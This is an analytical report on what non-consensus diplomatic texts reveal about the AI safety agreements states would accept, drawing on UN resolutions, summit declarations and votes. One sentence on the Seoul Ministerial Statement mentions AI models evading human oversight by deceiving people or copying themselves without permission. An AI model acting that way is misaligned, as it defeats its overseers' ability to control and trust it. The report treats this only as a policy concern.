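# What Non-Consensus Outcome Documents Reveal About Feasible AI Safety Agreements

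## What these documents are and how meetings produce them

An outcome document is a text issued at the end of a meeting of states to record what the participants agreed or discussed. At most meetings, the participants aim for a text that everybody can accept. When they fail, they usually still produce a document of another kind. The host may publish a declaration that only some governments sign, a majority may pass a resolution by vote, or the chair may write up the discussion on their own authority. These are called non-consensus outcome documents, and since the first global AI summit in 2023 they have made up a good part of the public record of what governments will and will not accept on AI.

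The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi closed in February 2026 with the New Delhi Declaration, which 89 countries and the European Union endorsed, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). Delegations from more than 100 countries attended, according to the Indian government's count in NeGD's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*. Ministers of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of governments that the OECD secretariat supports, met separately at the summit on 20 February. The agenda in *Revisit the OECD.AI Observatory’s activities at the India AI Impact Summit 2026* lists their meeting as a two-and-a-half-hour session closed to the public. The short summary that GPAI (2026) issued afterwards carries only the names of its two co-chairs, Josephine Teo of Singapore and Bae Kyunghoon of South Korea, so readers can't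 count the governments behind it as they can for the declaration.

### How a text gets made

The UN resolution that set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance is easy to follow because several of its drafts are public. Two ambassadors, from Costa Rica and Spain, co-facilitated the negotiations. They consulted member states in January and February 2025, then circulated the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a structured list of what they had heard, with a warning that the items were not necessarily proposed wording.

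The next document is the zero draft, the first full text that delegations can contest line by line. The zero draft for the AI panel appeared on 19 March. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes a two-tier panel, with 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General and an advisory committee of 40 elected by the General Assembly. By August, only a single body of 40 remained.

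As delegations work through a draft, it usually fills with square brackets. Walker and Boyer (2005), in *Multilateral Conferences and Diplomacy*, a glossary for UN delegates, explain that brackets mark words the conference has not yet agreed. In a made-up example, a draft might read "States [shall] [should, as appropriate,] report serious AI incidents" because one delegation wants a duty and another wants a suggestion. Both versions stay in the text until somebody gives way. Brackets are good evidence of where delegations disagree, but they overstate the disagreement. The glossary defines an "ambit claim" as a demand well beyond what a delegation expects to get, and delegations add some brackets only to trade them away later.

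The trading mostly happens off the record. The chair may ask a few delegations to form a small drafting group, ask a trusted delegate to broker agreement on one paragraph, or put forward a chair's text, which InforMEA's *Chair's text* defines as a proposal from the presiding officer to help the meeting reach consensus. A chair's summary, by contrast, describes a past discussion and proposes no wording for adoption. When time runs out, delegates sometimes "stop the clock" and continue past the official finish. Compromises made then tend to be vague, because a phrase that two sides can read differently is often the quickest way to reach agreement.

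Paragraph 8 of the UN resolution, on what should follow the first Dialogues, shows how bargaining changes a text. The United Nations' third revision of the *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) provided for consultations on "a Resolution on AI governance to be adopted" before a 2027 review. This task was new in that revision, as Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* pointed out. Three weeks later, the United Nations' fourth revision (2025) replaced the resolution with "a declaration reflecting common understandings", which states would still negotiate. The co-facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), called the fourth revision the final draft and put it under a silence procedure, which meant it would stand unless somebody objected by one o'clock the next afternoon.

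The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the version that states adopted on 26 August, dropped both the negotiations and the declaration. Paragraph 8 has only "consultations to agree on common understandings". Presumably at least one government objected in July, but the drafts do not identify it, and a reader who had only the final resolution could not tell that negotiations and a declaration had been proposed. The co-chairs of the next Dialogue, Mutryce Agatha Williams and Jihoon Cha, are now responsible for the consultations. The President of the General Assembly appointed them on 16 October 2026, and the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists their meeting for 3–4 May 2027 in New York.

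### Blocking, losing and staying away

The August resolution passed by consensus, which means it was adopted without a vote because no participant formally objected. Participants can disapprove of a resolution and still let it pass this way. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a guide for people who run student simulations, puts the share of Assembly resolutions adopted by consensus at roughly 80%, and notes that a single member's request for a vote breaks consensus even if the other 192 members are content.

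That gives an objector a lot of power, and most use it to bargain. A delegation threatens to block, the sponsors soften a paragraph, and the delegation lets the text through. But the threat has a limit where the rules permit a vote. The United Nations' *Action Phase*, a companion guide, warns that if one delegation pushes too far, the majority can call a vote, win it, and take back the concessions it had made. Other states could lose their concessions too, so they pressure the holdout.

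That limit disappears where custom or the rules exclude voting. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) work by consensus. States use this treaty to discuss autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. In *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, written for a disarmament campaign group, Varella (2024) reported that in November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure for the parties' annual meeting only if the others restricted observers, and that the parties ended up meeting in informal mode. Disarmament is an extreme but not unusual case. Prizeman (2026) notes that UN disarmament negotiations have traditionally sought consensus whatever the formal rules of the body.

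A state that joins a consensus with reservations can record them in an explanation of position. This is a statement of why a state voted as it did, why it joined or declined to join the consensus, or how it interprets the text. After the AI resolution passed, Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, warned other states not to mistake the group's flexibility for a retreat from its core priorities. The EU's speaker stressed the panel's scientific independence. Both remarks appear in the United Nations' press summary of the meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, but not in the resolution.

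In a vote, by contrast, a majority can pass a text over an objection, and everyone can see how each member voted. At that same August meeting, the United States called for a recorded vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of former Soviet republics. The result was 114 in favour, 1 against and 19 abstentions, which do not count towards the majority. The other 59 of the 193 members recorded neither a vote nor an abstention, for reasons that can range from deliberate avoidance to a delegate simply being absent.

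Each state may join or decline a sign-on declaration, so no state can block it or be outvoted. The organisers publish the text with a list of signatories, and a state that objects stays off the list, usually without giving a reason. Any count of signatures needs a date, because states can be added later. At the February 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 states present signed on the day, according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The Spanish foreign ministry's page for REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45. The New Delhi count rose from 86 countries in Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) to 89 countries and the EU a few days later.

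### Four kinds of document, and two specimens

The last row of this table is a borderline case. A watered-down mandate is formally a consensus text, but it belongs here because disagreement shaped it and is no longer visible in the text.

| Document | Who writes it | Status | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair's summary | The chair or co-chairs, with a secretariat's help | Binds no participant | Who held which view, how many held it, and often the fact of dissent |
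| Sign-on declaration | The host or organisers, after consulting invited states | Political commitment by the signatories only | Why the others declined, and what the drafters cut to win signatures |
| Text adopted by vote | The sponsoring states | Depends on the body; a General Assembly resolution only recommends | The tally, the co-sponsors and the explanations, which are in the meeting records |
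| Watered-down mandate | Facilitators or sponsors, under pressure from objectors | The same as any other resolution or decision of that body | The stronger wording, which survives only in earlier drafts |

Chairs' summaries need the most careful reading because they resemble agreements. In the GPAI statement, four of the six paragraphs open with "Ministers and Heads of Delegation" underscoring, commending or welcoming something, but the co-chairs don't say how many of them did so. They list six projects that ministers highlighted as priorities, including better data on computing capacity and further analysis of agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), but don't name the countries behind any of them. They also record no objections, perhaps because like-minded governments discussing a work programme had none, or perhaps because the co-chairs thought a short public statement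 was the wrong place for them. The statement is decent evidence of what GPAI will work on, but almost none of what any one member would accept.

The other document is looser still. In July 2025 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, held an AI Governance Dialogue in Geneva, co-chaired by Majed Al Mesmar, a telecoms regulator from the United Arab Emirates, and Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI. Their *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) sets out ten points, nearly all stating what governance "should" do, and attributes none of them to a speaker. It ends by describing the points as "the co-chairs' vision" and, in the next sentence, as "the commitment of diverse stakeholders", though they can hardly be both. More than ten thousand people from around 170 countries took part in the event, and the statement mentions no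 step at which any of them approved the text.

The summary's ninth point is that governing computing resources and large foundation models becomes more important as the models grow more capable. Somebody looking for signs that states would accept limits on computing power could easily quote that line as the view of 170 countries, when it is the view of two people. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) presents the summary again, under the title "Ten Pillars for AI Governance", as a possible input to the UN's own Dialogue. The co-chairs of the UN Dialogue also write a summary that states do not negotiate. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* notes that the lack of negotiation reduces that summary's political weight.

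### Binding force and verification

Nearly all the AI texts relevant here are non-binding. Walker and Boyer call a text binding if it creates an obligation under international law, unlike declaratory resolutions, voluntary codes of conduct and political commitments. A treaty binds the states that consent to it, typically through domestic ratification, which can take years. Governments can finish a declaration in a week because it needs no ratification, and they break no law if they later ignore it.

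Treaties on weapons often include verification, the means by which parties check that others keep a commitment. Inspectors may count missiles, for example, or take samples at a chemical plant. Parties to an arms control agreement can also "black-box" a factory, which means exempting it from inspection because they can get enough assurance in other ways, such as by monitoring what enters and leaves.

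AI is much harder to inspect. A trained model is a set of files that can be copied to another continent within hours, so watching a company delete one copy proves little about the rest. Training happens in privately owned data centres, and from the outside, a data centre training frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) can look much like one doing ordinary commercial work. An inspector who tests a model closely enough to learn what it can do may also learn how the company built it or, if it is a military system, how to defeat it. The black-box idea does carry over to some extent, since outsiders could track the chips and electricity going into a building, but those figures help estimate how much computing happens there and reveal little about its purpose. These difficulties explain the interest in verification-light commitments, which are meant to hold with little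 or no inspection because a breach would be visible anyway or would bring little gain.

### The forums

Eight forums produce most of the relevant texts. The AI summit series began at Bletchley Park in Britain, then met in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The New Delhi summit was the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The UN's Global Dialogue drew delegations from 163 countries to its first session in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a separate summit series that met in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña. The G7 is a group of seven large Western-aligned economies, and APEC is a Pacific Rim trade forum whose 2025 leaders' declaration touched on AI (APEC, 2025). Of the eight, only the G7 excludes China by its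 membership, which limits what its texts can show about agreement between the two leading AI powers.

| Forum | Who takes part | How it decides | What an objector can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series | States the host invites, alongside companies and civil society | Sign-on declaration | Stay off the list |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members and other stakeholders; non-military AI only | Takes no decisions at its sessions; co-chairs write a summary | Speak, and hope the co-chairs record it |
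| UN General Assembly and its six Main Committees | All 193 members; the First Committee handles disarmament | Consensus by preference, otherwise a majority of those voting; two-thirds in plenary on "important questions" | Call a vote, oppose or abstain, explain its position |
| UN Security Council | 15 members, five of them permanent | On substance, nine votes in favour and no permanent member against | Veto, if permanent; otherwise vote no |
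| CCW | States that have joined the treaty | Consensus | Block |
| REAIM summits | States that accept an invitation; 85 in 2026 | Sign-on declaration | Stay off the list |
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, with the EU | Consensus; never votes | Block, or bargain the wording down |
| APEC | 21 member economies, including the US, China and Russia | Consensus by custom; commitments are voluntary | Block, or bargain the wording down |

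## How to infer a state's position from a text, a signature or a refusal

The forum largely determines what evidence an objecting government leaves of its position. An analyst who wants to know what a government would accept on AI therefore has to combine documents from several meetings and decide how much weight to give each.

An analyst first collects the papers, then compares the versions, lists what changed, works out what each refusal was about, looks for a second source, and finally writes down how confident they are in the conclusion.

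### Collecting and comparing the papers

A full file on an outcome document includes the drafts, the final text, the list of signatories, the votes and the explanations of position. For disarmament texts, Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* lists who asked for a vote on each draft, who explained their vote, and the results in both the First Committee and the full Assembly. In 2025 the First Committee passed only 14 of its 63 texts without a vote, and delegations requested 160 votes on texts or parts of texts, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

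Vote tallies, like signature counts, need a date, and they also need the name of the body that voted. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the First Committee vote on AI in nuclear command systems was 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. Some weeks later, the full Assembly voted on the same text 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Delegates also make mistakes when voting. The official United Nations record of the Second Committee's 2025 session notes that Micronesia, Nepal and Serbia had meant to vote in favour of one of the drafts.

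To compare the versions, the analyst puts them in columns and marks each change as a cut, a weakening or a qualification. A cut removes words. A weakening keeps the subject but lowers the demand, as when "shall" becomes "should". A qualification adds a way out, such as "as appropriate" or "in accordance with national law". In paragraph 8 of the UN resolution on the AI panel, the promised resolution became a declaration (a weakening), and the declaration was then removed (a cut).

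A final text alone can mislead about a state's position. In its 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, the Assembly called on the CCW parties to work towards completing a set of elements for an instrument, with a view to future negotiations. That is several steps short of calling for a treaty. Only the drafts could show whether the sponsors started with this cautious wording or an objector forced them to adopt it.

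### What the refusal was about

Suppose a draft would require states to report serious AI incidents to a UN office, and five states refuse it, each with a different type of objection. Each type leaves the drafters with a different option.

| Objection type | What the state refuses | What a drafter could try |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | Telling anyone about incidents, because reports would expose its companies or its military | A narrower definition of an incident |
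| Forum | Reporting to a UN office, though it might report to allies | The same duty in another body |
| Legal form | A treaty obligation, though it might report voluntarily | A political commitment |
| Checking | Letting outsiders read company logs to confirm the reports | Reporting only incidents that outsiders would notice anyway |
| Absence of a rival | Reporting while a competitor does not | A clause that takes effect once both have joined |

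States can vote "no" on the same text for different kinds of reasons. In late November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) summarises the reasons that delegations gave. The United States objected to the substance, because it thought the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, raised something closer to a forum objection. It complained that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital process before discussions there had properly begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.

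The UK said only that the vote proved there was no consensus, which fits none of the types. EconoTimes gives no reasons for Japan, Paraguay, Switzerland or Norway, so those four can't be classified without their statements. At least the EU and Canada, among the 57, do not oppose AI governance. Yes votes and abstentions also reflect a mix of positions. Mexico voted yes but asked the sponsors to respect the mandates of the existing panel and Dialogue, and Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the next Dialogue.

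Some refusals have nothing to do with AI. When the Assembly approved the 40 members of its scientific panel in February 2026, Ukraine abstained because it objected to one of them, the Russian expert Andrei Neznamov, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Without that explanation, an analyst could easily have concluded that Ukraine had little enthusiasm for scientific advice on AI. Similarly, at the Second Committee meeting that approved the Russian draft, the United States refused to support a text on sand and dust storms because it referred to meetings in Tehran.

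### A second source, and a sentence that others can overturn

An explanation of position is the government's own account of its motives, so it needs to be checked against other evidence, such as speeches in the Assembly's General Debate. Leaders can raise any subject in the debate, which is held each September, and *Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data* (2017) introduced a collection of these speeches as evidence of what states want. The speeches have only recently become useful for studying positions on AI. In September 2026, 128 delegations addressed the subject, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Assembly president's closing remarks in Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026).

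A state's speeches and votes can suggest different positions. *Disunited Nations?* (2018) points out that in 1974, the year Turkey invaded Cyprus, the estimated voting positions of Greece and Turkey were the most similar among NATO members, while their General Debate speeches were plainly hostile. The votes were good evidence of which camp the two countries belonged to, but not of how they felt about each other. An analyst who finds such a split on AI should ask which source bears on the question rather than average the two.

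The last step is to write the inference down so that someone else could overturn it. For example, in February 2026 a US official, Lauren Lovelace, called the UN's scientific panel on AI "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence", as The Republic reported. Three months earlier, in explaining its vote against the military AI resolution, the US delegation had warned of a global governance regime with centralised control. The two statements agree, though they come from different debates. A fair summary would be: "As of November 2026, this US administration objects to the UN as a forum for governing AI (high confidence). American support for a new UN body on AI would overturn this." It would be a mistake to add that Washington rejects any particular safety measure, because neither statement is about one.

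### Ranking the evidence by its cost

Evidence that a state is willing is stronger when it is what political scientists call a costly signal, one that an unwilling state would have found expensive to send. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) distinguishes four types. A state can pay at once and never recover the money (sunk costs), commit to paying later (installment costs), pay at once but earn some of it back (reducible costs), or arrange to suffer only if it breaks its word (tying hands). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the four types to AI and classifies votes in multilateral bodies as tying hands.

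In Quek's experiments, each mechanism could make a sender more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when they were low. That is discouraging for most of the documents here, because a government can go back on a vote or a signature on a non-binding text at fairly little cost. Some evidence is still more costly for a government to give than other evidence, and the table lists it from most to least costly.

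| Evidence | What it costs the state | What it supports | What would overturn the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded objection to a named phrase | Shows its hand, and others can quote it later | The state rejects that wording | It accepts the same phrase elsewhere, or traded the objection away |
| Vote | Public and permanent, but on a whole text | The state prefers no text to this one, or the reverse | An explanation about something else, a correction, a different vote later |
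| Refusal to sign | Annoys the host, but needs no reason | Something about the text or the event was unacceptable | A late signature, or evidence of a quarrel with the host |
| Silence | Almost nothing | The state could live with the text that day | A later vote or statement against it |
| A chair's "some delegations" | Nothing to any identifiable state | Somebody probably raised the point | The speakers' own statements |

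The order is approximate. A separate vote on one paragraph is nearly as precise as a spoken objection to it, and refusing to join a close ally's declaration may do a state more diplomatic harm than voting no at the UN in New York.

A state's silence is especially uncertain evidence of its position. In its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries*, the UN's International Law Commission treats silence as evidence that a state accepted a practice as law only if the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. The American silence on the AI resolution of August 2025 meets both conditions, since the US delegation called a vote on another text at the same meeting. But six months later the United States voted against the panel's members, so even good evidence from silence can quickly go out of date.

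### What a signature is worth in numbers

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how far a signature should move an estimate. The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose an analyst starts with a probability of 0.3 that a state is willing, meaning that it would bear real costs to keep a commitment on AI. The state then signs a declaration that costs nothing. A willing state would sign with probability 0.95, and an unwilling one with probability 0.85, because signing is free publicity. The new estimate is

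(0.3 × 0.95) ÷ (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.85) = 0.285 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 0.32

The signature has hardly changed anything. Now suppose that the text demands something expensive, such as letting outsiders test models before release, so that a willing state signs with probability 0.8 and an unwilling one with probability 0.2. The estimate becomes

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 0.63

The strength of a signature as evidence depends on the ratio of the two signing probabilities, which is about 1.1 for the text that demands nothing of its signatories and 4 for the demanding one. The conclusion also depends on the starting probability, so an analyst who began at 0.1 would reach only about 0.31 after a state signed the demanding text.

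When a text requires nothing of a state, refusing it is much more informative than accepting it. On the same numbers, a willing state refuses such a text 5% of the time and an unwilling state 15%, so a refusal lowers the estimated probability that the state is willing from 0.3 to about 0.13. But the result depends heavily on those small percentages. If willing states refuse 10% of the time, perhaps because some dislike the host, the same refusal lowers the estimate only to 0.22. The analyst therefore has to identify the type of objection before calculating.

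Ten signatures on harmless declarations are little more evidence of a state's position than one, because a foreign ministry that signs one such declaration will usually sign the next for the same reasons. If the signatures were independent, ten would raise the estimate to about 0.57, nearly as far as a single signature that places a burden on the state.

Nobody can measure figures like 0.95 and 0.85 for a real government, and two careful analysts could choose different ones. The exercise is useful mainly because the analyst has to ask how often an unwilling state would have done the same thing.

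### Why a few AI votes can't place a state on a scale

Where votes are plentiful, political scientists estimate positions statistically. Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, used General Assembly votes from 1946 to 2012 to place states on a single line that reflects their attitude to the US-led liberal order. A state's place on the line is its ideal point. Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, writes the core of the model like this:

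Zᵢₜᵥ = βᵥθᵢₜ + εᵢₜᵥ

Z is the leaning of state *i* in session *t* towards resolution *v*, and θ is the state's ideal point. β measures how sharply the resolution divides states along the line, and in which direction. ε is random noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each resolution has two cutpoints. A state votes no if Z is below the lower cutpoint, votes yes if Z is above the upper one, and abstains if Z is in between.

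In a made-up resolution with β = −1 and cutpoints at −1 and 0, a state in the middle of the line (θ = 0) has a 50% chance of voting yes, 34% of abstaining and 16% of voting no. For a state well towards the American end (θ = 2), the chance of a no rises to 84% and the chance of a yes falls to 2%. If β were zero, both states would have the same chances, and we could learn nothing from the vote about where either stood.

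In real data only the votes are visible, so researchers have to estimate the ideal points, the β values and the cutpoints together. Resolutions that recur year after year help keep the scale constant, and a smoothing rule keeps a state's estimated position from jumping between sessions. This takes many votes. Chupilkin used 5,555 contested resolutions, about 70 per session, to see where four language models would fall among the states. Even then, the estimates converged unevenly for resolutions that carried little information.

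AI has produced only a handful of votes. Late in 2025 the Assembly adopted three resolutions on military uses of AI:

| Resolution | Yes | No | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command systems | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| AI in the military domain | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi opposed all three. An analyst who had only these votes would have to give all five the same ideal point, although nobody thinks the United States and Russia want the same things from AI.

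Simpler measures of agreement have the same weakness. One that Chupilkin also uses scores a no as −1, an abstention as 0 and a yes as 1. It adds up the squared differences between two states' scores over N votes, divides by 4N and subtracts the result from 1. On the three military texts, the United States and Russia get a perfect score of 1. Adding the February 2026 vote on the scientific panel, where the United States voted no and Russia yes, lowers the score to 0.75. With so few votes, the score depends largely on which ones are included.

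Carroll's bibliography of the field credits John Londregan with showing that standard estimates of voters' positions are biased unless the number of choices is large. *Ideal Point Estimation with a Small Number of Votes* (Bailey 2001) partly addresses this by adding background facts about each voter, such as a legislator's party. For states, these might be alliances or income. But with only four or five votes, the estimate would mostly reflect those background facts rather than how the state voted.

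A single dimension may also not fit the subject. Six of the nine states that opposed the nuclear command text have nuclear weapons (Israel has never confirmed its own), and that explains why Britain, France, Russia and North Korea voted together better than their attitudes to the liberal order do. Bailey and Voeten (2018), in *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting*, accept that particular issues such as arms control may need their own ideal points. The model also assumes that an abstention lies halfway between yes and no. Goplerud, in *A Unified Framework for Ideal Point Estimation*, provides a way to drop that assumption. This might be useful for the AI votes, because Ukraine abstained over a Russian expert and Zambia over funding, and neither abstention expressed partial support.

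A state's general ideal point can still serve as a starting estimate of its position on AI. A vote on AI that matches this estimate adds little information, but an unexpected one, such as a vote that puts France beside Russia, is worth explaining.

### Where the method can mislead

Chairs choose what to record. Tallberg argues in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations* that states give a chair power because they need someone to manage the agenda, broker deals and represent the group. The chair then controls the procedure and knows privately what each side would accept. Under some conditions, the chair can use both advantages to tilt the result. A chair who writes a summary alone has even more discretion.

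There are some limits on how far a chair can slant a summary. The political scientists Blavoukos and Bourantonis note that a chair's mandate, resources and decision rules constrain what the chair can do. Walker and Biedenkopf (2020), in *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?*, add from climate negotiations that parties let a chair mediate only if they trust the chair's competence and good faith, so a chair known for slanting things would soon have little influence. These limits are weaker for summaries than for negotiated texts, however, because a summary doesn't need the delegations' acceptance. The best protection is to compare the summary with the speakers' own statements. If those aren't public, the summary is useful for little more than listing the topics discussed.

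Consensus also lets states that object quietly go unnoticed when another objects openly. When the CCW parties agreed in November 2026 to little more than further talks on autonomous weapons, press accounts differed on whether there was one objector or as many as five. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to Russia's opposition. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also names the United States. BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations*, a brief based on a Guardian report, adds that Britain, France and Germany also resisted being bound.

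When a state has kept quiet, the analyst can look for a related question on which every state had to vote. Britain and France had to take a position when the nuclear command resolution came up, and both voted no. If there is no such vote, the analyst should treat a quiet state's position as unknown rather than assume the state was content. Sponsors' accounts of their opponents need similar care. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, presented the Second Committee vote as a win over Western opposition, though Japan and Paraguay also voted against the draft and 47 states abstained.

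A state may refuse a text to send a message to voters at home or to the host. Klare connects the American votes of 2025 with President Trump's talk of winning a race for dominance in AI, and a United Nations summary of the 2024 disarmament votes attributes the lack of consensus partly to delegations that put domestic politics first. If a state raises the same objection in New York, Geneva and A Coruña, it is probably not quarrelling with the host. Domestic motives are harder to rule out, but they don't make a refusal any less real. A government that has promised its voters to stay out of global AI rules may find it harder to change course than one with a technical complaint about the text. New wording probably won't change that government's position, so its recorded objection is a poor guide to redrafting.

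Finally, a state's position can change with its government. The United States voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024, under President Biden, and against a similar one in 2025, under President Trump. An analyst could not have predicted the reversal from a careful reading of the 2024 vote. Analysts can only attach a date and a government to each inference, and treat it as lapsed after a change of power until the new government repeats the position. The forum matters even within one government, since the Trump administration signed the New Delhi Declaration in the same month that it voted against the UN panel.

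## How summit declarations record disagreement about frontier risk

The AI summits suit this kind of analysis because many of the same governments attended all four, and each summit produced a text with a list of supporting countries. Between 2023 and 2026, the list grew from 28 countries to almost 90, while the texts went from explicitly warning of severe risk to not mentioning it. The evidence only partly supports the conclusion that the hosts dropped the warning to win more countries' support.

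### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain held the first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, in November 2023 and invited a fairly small group. All 28 countries represented and the EU agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. They wrote that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intended or not, and that they were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The United States and China agreed to this wording. Britain had not invited Russia. The only commitment with a date was to meet again in 2024.

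At the Seoul summit of May 2024, states issued two main texts, and companies made separate safety promises. On the first day, the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which is more specific about danger. The ministers wrote that severe risks could come from a model that helped non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or from one that evaded human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also wanted proposals on risk thresholds, the points beyond which a model would be too dangerous without safeguards, in time for the next summit in France.

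China sent a delegation to the ministers' session, but its name is on neither text. Its reason is hard to classify without an explanation from Beijing. It may have disliked the thresholds, which would be an objection to substance, or it may equally have resented being excluded from the leaders' session the day before, which would be closer to an objection to the forum. Brazil and Ireland had also agreed to the Bletchley text and are missing from the ministers' list. Ireland's absence is a reason not to read too much into a missing name, since Ireland belongs to the EU, which did sign.

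### Paris, where two allies refused for different reasons

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and held it in February 2025. About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The signatories praised the earlier summits' work on safety and said they would keep addressing the risks AI poses to information integrity, mainly disinformation. They did not mention catastrophic harm or set any thresholds. They also reaffirmed support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue that the UN was preparing to create.

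The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris declaration. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, a newsletter article on the summit, reports that a British spokesperson complained that the declaration lacked practical clarity on AI governance and did too little about national security. It also reports that Vice President JD Vance criticised Europe's "excessive regulation" and warned against cooperating with China. Vance did not explain the American refusal point by point in his speech, but the declaration endorsed two UN bodies that Washington later opposed.

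Both governments objected to the substance, but a redraft with firmer language on governance and security, which would have satisfied the British government, would probably have made the US government less willing to sign. The list of signatories alone does not show this difference.

Britain's explanation needs checking against its later behaviour. A year afterwards it signed the New Delhi Declaration, which is no clearer on governance and has very little on security. Either Britain had reasons beyond those it stated, or it had come to expect less of summits. Its later statements at the UN suggest that it does want stronger content, so its signature is poor evidence that it was satisfied with the New Delhi text.

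### New Delhi, counted properly

The published totals for New Delhi differ, but they can be reconciled by accounting for late signatories and two international organisations. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), so the early reports of "86" and "88" describe the same list. The copy of the declaration on the website of India's embassy in Belgrade, AI Impact Summit (2026), lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, for a total of 89. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* gives 91 countries and organisations, which fits 89 countries plus the same two organisations. Casovan's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* describes all 91 as countries, probably by mistake. The Indian government confirmed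 the late signatories in Digital India's *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*.

The state broadcaster News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the result as "a broad-based global consensus". This misuses the word, at least in its diplomatic sense, because the governments that did not endorse the declaration may well have objected to it.

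The list of signatories is still remarkable, as it includes the United States, China and Russia, along with Iran, Israel, Cuba and Ukraine. A text that all these governments can sign probably requires very little of any of them, and the wording supports this. The words "risk", "safety" and "governance" do not appear, while "voluntary" appears ten times. The signatories "take note" of a charter, platform or playbook six times. At the UN, this phrase expresses neither approval nor disapproval, and New Delhi's drafters would have known that.

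The signatories came closest to addressing frontier risk when they said it remains important to understand "potential security aspects". They then recognised the importance of voluntary measures led by industry and of "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". A government could cite either qualification, "appropriate" or "that enable innovation", against almost any rule it disliked. The statement contains no deadlines and, as AFP reported in Free Malaysia Today, no concrete commitments to regulate AI. Separately, AI companies made two pledges, neither of which addresses severe risk. Nolan describes these as publishing data on how people use their systems and testing the systems in more languages.

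Opinions of the result varied, even among people who wanted more from it. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told AFP that the American signature signaled an industry-approved agenda. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and hoped governments would build binding ones on them. Casovan, who attended, was surprised by how much delegates talked about cooperation and felt that the discussions had almost returned to those of the first summit. If so, very little of that appears in the declaration.

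### What Washington signed and what it rejected

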